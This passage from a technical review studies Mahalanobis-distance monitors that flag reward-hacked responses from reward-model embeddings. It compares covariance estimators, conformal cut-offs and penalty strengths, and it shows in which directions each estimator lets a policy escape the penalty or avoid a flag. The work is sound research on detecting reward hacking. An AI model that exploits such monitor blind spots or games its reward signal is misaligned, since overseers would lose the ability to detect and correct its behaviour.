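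Variation in embedding length can hide a signal in a low-variance direction. Suppose an ordinary embedding of length 100 and an outlier of length 50 both deviate by 1 along such a direction. They contribute equally to the score. Normalising both to unit length changes the deviations to 0.01 and 0.02, and the outlier then contributes four times as much.

Normalising also changes which directions have low variance. Suppose embeddings have an average length of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and all point within 0.2 radians of a common direction. Before normalising, the variance along that direction is about 0.04. Afterwards, the component along it lies between 0.98 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.0001. PCA would have kept this direction before normalising but could now discard it among the first, even though a response whose embedding points well away from the common direction would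 lie many standard deviations from the mean along it.

Some evidence goes against normalising. Di Salvo and colleagues compared features from before and after an image model's final normalisation layer. The normalised features improved the other detectors but worsened the paper's own score, which relies on low-variance residual directions. They suggest that the layer evens out the variances and suppresses the signal in those directions. Janiak and colleagues divided each vector by its length raised to a power β, where 0 changes nothing and 1 gives unit length, and tested a range of values. The best β varied widely between models and outlier sets, and was sometimes negative. A rule that chose β from ordinary images alone gave an average error of 35.3% on the 12 ImageNet models, slightly lower than with unit length.

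None of these studies normalised the embeddings of a reward model. Many language models, including the Llama family, already rescale the final vector to a fixed root-mean-square length and then multiply each entry by a learned constant. Embedding lengths may therefore vary less than in the image classifiers, so normalising may help less. Developers can plot the lengths of their reference embeddings to check how much they vary.

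### Why the results conflict

Three differences between the experiments could explain the conflict, but none of them does so alone.

The type of outlier seems to matter most. Whether an outlier breaks a regularity that every ordinary example shares, or differs along features that already vary among ordinary examples, may matter more than how similar it is to the ordinary data. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary set and a single Gaussian for all classes, Kamoi and Kobayashi report an AUROC of 93.92% on house numbers, which are far from the CIFAR-10 categories. Ren and colleagues, using a different network, report 83.81% on CIFAR-100, which contains objects similar to those in CIFAR-10. However, low-variance components detected defects such as scratches on bottles well, even though a photograph of a scratched bottle is close to one of an intact bottle. A scratch breaks a regularity, while a new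 kind of animal may differ mainly in shape and colour. Among exploitative responses, a page of one repeated word probably breaks a regularity too, but padding probably doesn't, because ordinary answers already vary in length.

Whether a network was fine-tuned on the ordinary data does not predict the result either. Rippel and colleagues and *ReMaD* both used networks without fine-tuning, but low-variance components were valuable in the first study and mildly harmful in the second. The two CIFAR studies both used networks trained on the ordinary set, and they also got opposite results. Fine-tuning may still have an effect, since it let the plain score catch up with the relative score in most of Ren and colleagues' tests.

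The studies also used reference sets of different sizes, but estimation error cannot explain their conflicting results. Low-variance directions hurt detection in studies with tens of thousands to more than a million training images, where their variances are estimated accurately, and helped on the small industrial datasets, where the estimates are much worse. Estimation error would predict the opposite pattern, although it is a further problem when preference pairs are few.

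### Truly low variance and variance underestimated by chance

A sample eigenvalue can be small because ordinary responses hardly vary along that direction, or because of the Marchenko–Pastur spread, which produces small eigenvalues even when all the true variances are equal.

A direction with truly low variance deserves a large weight if outliers deviate along it, but if its variance is underestimated, every new response scores high along it, whether hacked or ordinary. Rippel and colleagues found both effects together on a smaller network, after enlarging the reference set with altered copies and setting a threshold for a 0.3% false-alarm rate.

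| Components kept | Normal images flagged | Defects flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest, holding 99% of the variance | 5.8% | 66.1% | 90.3% |
| All | 13.5% | 80.2% | 93.2% |
| Smallest, holding 1% | 18.9% | 83.2% | 93.7% |

The low-variance components ranked images best but produced the most false alarms. One would expect this if the components carried useful signal but their estimated variances were too small, although non-Gaussian features may also have contributed.

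### A split-sample check

Developers can separate the two cases by finding the directions on one half of the reference set and measuring their variance on the other:

1. Divide the prompts at random into halves A and B, and keep all responses to a prompt in the same half. Otherwise, the two halves share information about the prompt.
2. Compute the mean and sample covariance of half A, then its principal directions u₁, u₂, … and their eigenvalues a₁, a₂, ….
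3. Along each direction, compute the variance of half B, measured from B's own mean. Call it bⱼ. Half B played no part in choosing the direction, so bⱼ is an unbiased estimate of the true variance there.
4. Average the aⱼ and bⱼ in groups of neighbouring directions. With 300 independent responses in B, a single bⱼ has a standard error of about 8%, and a group average is more precise.
5. Compare the two averages in each group, and compare the b averages across groups.
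6. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the results.

A large ratio b/a shows that half A underestimated the variance, but the true variance may still be low. For example, suppose there are 128 dimensions and 300 independent responses in each half. If every true variance is 1, the smallest eigenvalue in A is about 0.12 and the variance along its direction in B is about 1, a ratio of 8. If instead 64 directions have variance 1 and the other 64 have variance 0.01, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.0018 and B's variance along its direction is about 0.013, a ratio of 7. In the first case b is the same for every group, so the directions that appear to have low variance do so only by chance. In the second case b falls from about 1 to 0.013 because half of the directions really do have low variance.

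The second case also shows why a true low-variance direction needs a corrected weight, since its weight from the sample is about 560 but 1/b is about 79. Replacing each a with the corresponding b estimates the true variance along a sample direction, as nonlinear shrinkage does, but without a formula for the spread of eigenvalues.

With 1,000 preference pairs and a width of 4,096, half A contains 1,000 responses and has variance in at most 999 directions. The remaining directions, at least 3,097 of them, all have zero variance in A and can't be ranked, so the check gives only one average for them. Half A is also smaller than the full reference set, so the check overstates the errors when d is well below n. Developers with little data can use nine tenths of the prompts to find the directions and one tenth to measure variance, rotating through all ten parts.

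Developers can use the same variances to test for signal. If they divide the average squared deviation of hacked responses by aⱼ, they will find an apparent excess even where hacked and ordinary responses vary equally. Dividing by bⱼ avoids this, as does dividing by the average squared deviation of ordinary responses to the same prompts.

### What would settle the matter for reward models

The deciding experiment needs hacked responses whose labels do not depend on the score. GPT-4's labels in the InfoRM experiments qualify, but they cover only visible symptoms. Researchers could add known types of exploits, such as padding, flattery and confident errors, or ask human experts to find responses whose rewards rose while their quality fell. The experiment needs separate results for each type, since types may deviate along different directions. It also needs an ordinary response to the same prompt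 as each hacked one, so that differences in topic are not mistaken for hacking.

Researchers would then estimate the covariance from SFT responses at several values of n, perhaps from 1,000 to 100,000 at a width of 4,096. At each n, they would group directions by split-sample variance and measure the excess of hacked over ordinary responses in each group. They would also compute AUROC as they add groups, first starting from the high-variance end and then from the low-variance end.

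Directions need to be measured in groups because an excess too small to detect in one direction can still matter when added across many. A 5% excess in each of 4,096 independent directions shifts the total score by 2.3 standard deviations. With 200 hacked responses, the standard error for one direction is about 10%, but averaging over 100 independent directions reduces it to 1%.

If low-variance groups have no excess even at the largest n, projection loses nothing on the tested exploits. If they have a clear excess at large n but detect poorly at small n, shrinkage or more SFT responses would be better than projection. If the excess is still usable at n = 1,000, the plain score with corrected variances may be enough. To test the score as a penalty, researchers would also have to train a policy against each version and repeat the measurements on the policy's responses.

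Parts of this experiment have been done. Miao and colleagues tested the full score, but not individual directions, on responses with separate labels. Talur and colleagues varied the number of points used to estimate the covariance for intent detection, also with the full score. Janiak and colleagues came closest to measuring each direction separately, but they used image models and did not vary n. None of these groups ran the full experiment on a reward model, and it is unclear whether anyone else has.

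## How the choice changes which responses are flagged

A four-dimensional example shows how much the estimators differ. Suppose the sample covariance has eigenvalues 100, 1, 0.01 and 0, where the zero stands for the many directions in which a small reference set has no variance. Three responses each deviate from the mean along one direction. Response A is 20 units out in the first direction, which is two standard deviations. Response B is 0.5 units out in the third, which is five standard deviations. Response C is 3 units out in the fourth, where the standard deviation is zero.

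The table lists their scores under each estimator. The shared residual variance in the fifth row is 0.005, the average of the two discarded eigenvalues. The last row gives the score minus a background score, which is computed from the same mean and a covariance with eigenvalues 400, 1, 0.01 and 1. In that row, a ridge term of 0.1 is added to both covariances.

| Estimator | A | B | C | Order, highest first |
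|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse | 4.0 | 25 | 0 | B, A, C |
| Ridge term of 0.1 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 90 | C, A, B |
| Linear shrinkage, α = 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.10 | 3.6 | A, C, B |
| Top two components | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | A, then B and C tied |
| Top two plus shared residual variance | 4.0 | 50 | 1,800 | C, B, A |
| Relative score, ridge term of 0.1 | 3.0 | 0 | 82 | C, A, B |

Response A scores between 3.0 and 4.3 under every estimator, because the first direction has so much variance that no estimator changes its weight much. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the scores of B and C.

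Replacing the pseudoinverse with a ridge term of 0.1 moves C from last to first, because the weight on its direction rises from 0 to 10. B's score falls from 25 to 2.3 because the ridge term is ten times the variance in its direction. C's score grows without limit as the ridge term shrinks towards zero, but at exactly zero the pseudoinverse gives C a score of 0.

Linear shrinkage with α = 0.1 is equivalent, apart from a constant factor, to a ridge term of about 2.8, which is 28 times the one in the row above. The term is this large because linear shrinkage scales it by the average variance of 25, nearly all of which comes from the eigenvalue of 100. C's score drops to 3.6 and B's falls almost to zero, so A ranks first. A overtakes C at a ridge term of 2.3, or α = 0.084, so C would rank first with α = 0.08 and A with α = 0.09.

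Projection onto the top two components ignores both B and C, and adding the shared residual variance includes them again. In the relative score, A's score falls by a quarter because the background varies more widely in the first direction. B's score falls to zero because both covariances have variance 0.01 in its direction. C loses only 8 of its 90 points.

### Ranking errors and threshold errors

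A monitor can go wrong in two ways. It makes a threshold error when its scores are in the right order but its cut-off is in the wrong place. For example, if an error doubles every score, doubling the cut-off corrects it. The monitor makes a ranking error when it scores an ordinary response above a hacked one, because then no cut-off can flag the hacked response without also flagging the ordinary one.

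With too few examples, the covariance estimate has errors that affect all directions equally, which shift the threshold, and errors that differ between directions, which change how responses are ranked. The chi-squared cut-off therefore fails, and replacing it recovers only part of the lost detection because the ranking errors remain.

### Setting a cut-off from held-out responses

A cut-off need not rely on any theoretical distribution. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that works with any score, including shrunk, projected and relative ones. It compares each new score with the scores of ordinary examples that played no part in building the detector. Applied to a reward model, the procedure has five steps:

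1. Divide the prompts into an estimation set and a calibration set, and keep all responses to one prompt on the same side.
2. Use the estimation set alone to compute everything that defines the score, including the mean, the covariance, the ridge term, the number of kept directions and any background.
3. Sample one SFT response to each of the N calibration prompts and score it.
4. For a new response z, compute

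$$p(z) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \hat s_i \ge \hat s(z)\}}{N+1},$$

   where ŝ₁, …, ŝ_N are the calibration scores.

5. Flag the response if p(z) is at most 0.01.

With N = 1,000, this rule flags any response that scores above the tenth-highest calibration score. If the new response is ordinary, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 scores, so the probability of a flag is at most 1%. This bound holds without a Gaussian assumption and at any dimension ratio, as long as the new response and the calibration responses are independent draws from the same distribution.

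Splitting by prompt preserves that condition. Without it, the calibration scores and the cut-off would be too low, just as leave-one-out scores are too low when developers remove only one of a prompt's two responses. The calibration prompts must also resemble those the policy will see, and they should not come from the reward model's training data.

The 1% rate applies to responses like those of the SFT model. Reinforcement learning is meant to change the responses, so a policy that has genuinely improved may have more than 1% of its responses flagged. Developers also need to recalibrate when they add a new task to the reference set. Talur and colleagues found that going from 3 intents to 20 brought unfamiliar requests 20% closer to the nearest intent's centre, which they point out undermines a fixed threshold.

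### How many held-out responses a 1% rate needs

The calibration set needs at least 99 examples, because with fewer the smallest possible p-value is above 0.01 and the rule flags nothing. But 99 are too few for a dependable false-flag rate. The 1% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, and any one set gives a cut-off that is somewhat too high or too low. Bates and colleagues show that the resulting false-flag rate has an exact beta distribution with parameters ℓ and N + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (N + 1)/100 rounded down. The last column of the table gives the central 95% of that distribution.

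| Calibration prompts | Cut-off | Actual false-flag rate, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | highest score | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10th-highest score | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100th-highest score | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With N prompts, the relative spread of the rate is about 1/√(0.01N), so halving it takes four times as many prompts. Bates and colleagues consider it quite possible for a nominal 1% rate to exceed 1.5% even with 1,600 calibration examples. Under the beta distribution, that chance is about 3%. Keeping the chance below 5% takes about 1,300 prompts, and keeping the rate below 1.2% with the same confidence takes about 7,500.

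Developers who only need an upper limit on the flag rate can use fewer calibration prompts. With 299 prompts and the highest calibration score as the cut-off, the probability that the rate exceeds 1% is 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. But the average rate drops to 0.33%, so the monitor misses more outliers.

These numbers are for prompts with one response each. If developers score two responses per prompt, and the two flags have a correlation of 0.5, then 1,600 responses to 800 prompts are equivalent to about 1,070 independent ones. New prompts are usually easy to find, since calibration needs no judgements. When they are scarce, *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) tests resampling methods that use the same ordinary data for estimation and calibration.

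Hidden outliers in the calibration set also move the cut-off. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that they usually make the rule too lenient, because they score higher than ordinary examples and inflate every p-value. Suppose the ten highest-scoring responses in a set of 1,000 SFT responses are degenerate repetitions. If the cut-off is the tenth-highest score, the monitor flags a new response only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring repetition. Developers can read the highest-scoring calibration responses before fixing the cut-off. Deleting all of them would make the rule too strict, since some are ordinary.

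### Judging many responses with one cut-off

Even when the false-positive rate is 1% as intended, most flags can be wrong. If 1% of a policy's responses are hacked and the monitor catches 80% of them, it flags 0.80% of all responses correctly and 0.99% wrongly. Developers who send flagged responses to human reviewers may therefore prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by using a stricter cut-off when few responses have small p-values.

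The procedure was designed for independent p-values, but here all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence as the main difficulty. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average over calibration sets.

Other ways of combining p-values can raise far too many false alarms. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of a batch's p-values to test whether the batch contains any outliers, and a developer might use it to check whether a policy has drifted. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test with a nominal 5% error rate raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the false-alarm rate is above 71%. This happens because a slightly unusual calibration set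 shifts every p-value the same way, and the shifts add up over a large batch. Bates and colleagues also give a corrected version of the test.

### Why a correct cut-off does not repair the ranking

Changing the cut-off cannot reorder the scores. In the four-dimensional example, suppose ordinary responses are Gaussian with exactly the estimated variances, so they never vary in the fourth direction. An ideal monitor would then flag both B and C. For each score, the table gives the cut-off that flags 1% of ordinary responses, which is the one a very large calibration set would give.

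| Estimator | Cut-off for a 1% rate | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse | 11.3 | B |
| Ridge term of 0.1 | 8.9 | C |
| Linear shrinkage, α = 0.1 | 7.5 | neither |
| Top two components | 9.2 | neither |
| Top two plus shared residual variance | 16.3 | B and C |
| Relative score, ridge term of 0.1 | 5.0 | C |

The six monitors have the same false-flag rate, but they flag four different sets of responses. Linear shrinkage does not flag C, although ordinary responses never vary in C's direction.

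The shared residual variance does best here because the example suits it. If the fourth direction instead had a true variance of 4, and the reference set were too small to reveal it, C would be only 1.5 standard deviations out and should pass. Under the ridge term of 0.1, ordinary responses would then score 40 on average from the fourth direction alone, and the calibrated cut-off would rise from 8.9 to about 267. C would pass, but so would B, and a response would have to be 16 standard deviations out in the first direction before the monitor flagged it. Calibration would remove the false alarms but leave the monitor nearly unable to detect outliers in the other three directions. The same would happen with the shared residual variance, whose cut-off would rise above 5,000.

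Calibration also equalises only the overall rate of false flags. As in the earlier mixture, most false flags still fall on prompts that allow more varied answers. Developers can set a separate cut-off for each kind of prompt, but each cut-off needs its own calibration prompts.

### The score as a penalty

A Mahalanobis score used as a monitor does not affect which responses the policy produces, but one used as a penalty does, because the policy is optimized to earn a high reward at a low penalty. When the reward is linear in the embedding, we can calculate the effect exactly.

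Let u be the deviation of a response's embedding from the reference mean, w the reward weights, and g the strength of a penalty on the squared score. The policy maximises

$$w^\top u - g\,u^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} u.$$

The gradient is w − 2gΣ̂⁻¹u. Setting it to zero gives the best move and the gain from making it:

$$u^* = \frac{\hat\Sigma w}{2g}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{w^\top\hat\Sigma w}{4g}.$$

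The reward rises by twice the net gain, and the penalty cancels half of that increase. Because wᵀΣ̂w is the estimated variance of the reward across reference responses, the policy gains most where this estimate is largest.

Along a principal direction with estimated variance λ̂ⱼ, the policy's best move is λ̂ⱼwⱼ/(2g) and the gain is λ̂ⱼwⱼ²/(4g). For a score that sets its weights in some other way, λ̂ⱼ is the reciprocal of the weight. A direction with zero weight therefore counts as having infinite variance, so the policy can move any distance along it without penalty, and the gain is unlimited if wⱼ is not zero.

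The table applies this to the same eigenvalues, with every reward weight set to 1 and g = 0.5, so the best move equals the estimated variance.

| Estimator | First direction | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | unlimited |
| Ridge term of 0.1 | 100 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Linear shrinkage, α = 0.1 | 93 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Top two components | 100 | 1 | unlimited | unlimited |
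| Top two plus shared residual variance | 100 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Relative score, ridge term of 0.1 | 133 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.11 |

Any positive ridge term makes the gain finite. The total gain is nearly the same under the ridge term and linear shrinkage, about 50.7 and 50.5, because most of it comes from the first direction. But linear shrinkage lets the policy move 2.5 units in the third direction, where ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 0.1. That is a move of 25 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 under the ridge term. The relative score removes the penalty in directions where foreground and background have equal variance. Where its weight is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus that grows with distance.

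In practice, the policy is still limited because it can reach only embeddings that some text produces, and developers often add a KL penalty. A move is unlimited only in the sense that the score does not limit it.

The reward a policy can gain in unseen directions also depends on the reward weights w in those directions. If the embeddings were fixed and the final layer started at zero, w would have no component outside the span of the differences between paired embeddings, so a policy would gain nothing by leaving that span. If the final layer started at random values instead, the component outside the span would be noise that the preference data never corrected. Reward models usually train the lower layers too, so the embeddings move during training and neither case holds exactly.

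Gains that are bounded in each direction can still be large in total. With 2,000 pooled responses at width 4,096, at least 2,097 directions have zero sample variance. The total gain available from them is κ‖w₀‖²/(4g), where w₀ is the part of w in those directions. If w favours no direction, w₀ accounts for 51% of the squared length of w. Raising the ridge term κ from 0.1 to 2.8 multiplies the total gain by 28.

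A flag and a penalty may therefore call for different ridge terms. A flag works best when the ridge term is close to the true variance in the unseen directions. If the reward weights there are mostly noise, a penalty should let the policy move very little, which calls for a smaller ridge term. The cost of a smaller one is that ordinary variation becomes expensive. For a policy whose responses have average deviation ū and covariance C, the average penalty is

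$$g\,\bar u^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\bar u + g\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma^{-1}C).$$

The second term penalizes variety even when the average response has not moved. For responses that vary in the same way as the SFT model's, the penalty is roughly g times the average held-out score. In 128 dimensions with 300 reference responses, that average is 226 instead of 128, so the penalty is 1.8 times what it should be. The policy can reduce it by making its responses more alike, especially in directions where the estimated variance is too low.

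### The unsquared penalty

Miao and colleagues penalise the square root of the score, as most pessimistic methods do, and the result is different in kind. The policy now maximises

$$w^\top u - \gamma\sqrt{u^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}u}.$$

Doubling u doubles both terms. Among all moves at an estimated distance r, the best one raises the reward by r√(wᵀΣ̂w), so the net gain is

$$r\left(\sqrt{w^\top\hat\Sigma w} - \gamma\right).$$

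If γ is larger than the square root, the policy does best to stay at the mean. If γ is smaller, every step further out is profitable and the gain has no limit, even when Σ̂ has an inverse. The penalty strength must therefore exceed the standard deviation of the reward across reference responses, as the estimated covariance implies it. With a ridge term, that means

$$\gamma > \sqrt{w^\top S w + \kappa\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

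The first term under the root is the sample variance of the reference rewards. Developers can compute it from one reward per response, and it is accurate even when S as a whole is badly estimated. With 2,000 independent responses, its standard error is about 3%. Only the second term depends on the choice of ridge. In the four-dimensional example with a ridge term of 0.1, γ must exceed 10.1. Under projection or the pseudoinverse, no γ is large enough if w has any component in an ignored direction.

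Consistent with this, the share of flagged responses in Miao and colleagues' experiments rose late in training whenever γ was below 0.1 and stayed low when γ was 0.1 or higher. They tried only a few values, so a gradual effect could look like a sharp change at 0.1. Their decoder is nonlinear, so the condition holds only approximately. A simple test would be to compare 0.1 with the standard deviation of the SFT responses' rewards.

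*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of penalty in two ways. The first lowers each response's reward by that response's uncertainty. The second, AdvPO, searches a confidence region around the estimated reward weights for the weights that are worst for the policy as a whole. Its penalty depends on the difference between the policy's average embedding and that of a set of reference responses, so it does not penalize variety among the policy's responses. The condition on the penalty's strength has the same form, with the paper's matrix in place of the covariance.

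That matrix is a sum over responses, not an average, so dividing their ridge term λ by the number of responses converts it to the scale used here. With 2,000 responses, λ = 1 corresponds to κ = 0.0005, and with 20,000 it corresponds to κ = 0.00005. A λ tuned on one dataset therefore gives a different κ on a dataset of a different size.

Zhang and colleagues first checked the uncertainty in a simulation, where a 13-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human judges and a 7-billion-parameter one learned from it. The uncertainty rose as the gap between the two models' rewards widened during training. They then trained policies on human preferences, and GPT-4 and human labellers compared the policies' responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first-named policy won and lost.

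| Comparison | Anthropic dialogues | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response penalty against no penalty | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
| AdvPO against per-response penalty | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute AdvPO's lead to its milder pessimism. The last row suggests that, at least for summarisation, much of the lead may come from good reference responses instead. In either case, how a penalty uses a covariance can matter a great deal even when the covariance stays the same.

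### Evidence from real reward models

No published study seems to have varied the covariance estimator on a real reward model and reported which responses gained or lost a flag. Among studies of reward models, Miao and colleagues' comparison of Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance comes closest, but it covers only the two ends of the shrinkage range.

Talur and colleagues varied the covariance estimator on intent detection, and their false-alarm rates put a lower limit on how many decisions changed. On ROSTD-Coarse, with the covariance estimated from 15 points, a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar requests also flagged 66% of ordinary ones under the sample covariance and 16% under shrinkage. At least half of the ordinary requests therefore went from flagged to passed. On CLINC150, with 750 points, the rates were 23% and 22%. Many decisions could still have changed there, because two scores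 can flag similar shares of requests without flagging the same ones.

A developer could measure how much the choice of estimator changes which responses a reward model's Mahalanobis scores flag, without any new judgements. They would fit several estimators to the same reference set, choose a cut-off for each that flags 1% of held-out responses, and apply them all to one set of policy responses. They could then compute the share of flagged responses that each pair of estimators has in common. An outlier may not be a hacked response, so someone would still have to read the responses on which the estimators disagree, but this is much less work than labelling the whole set.
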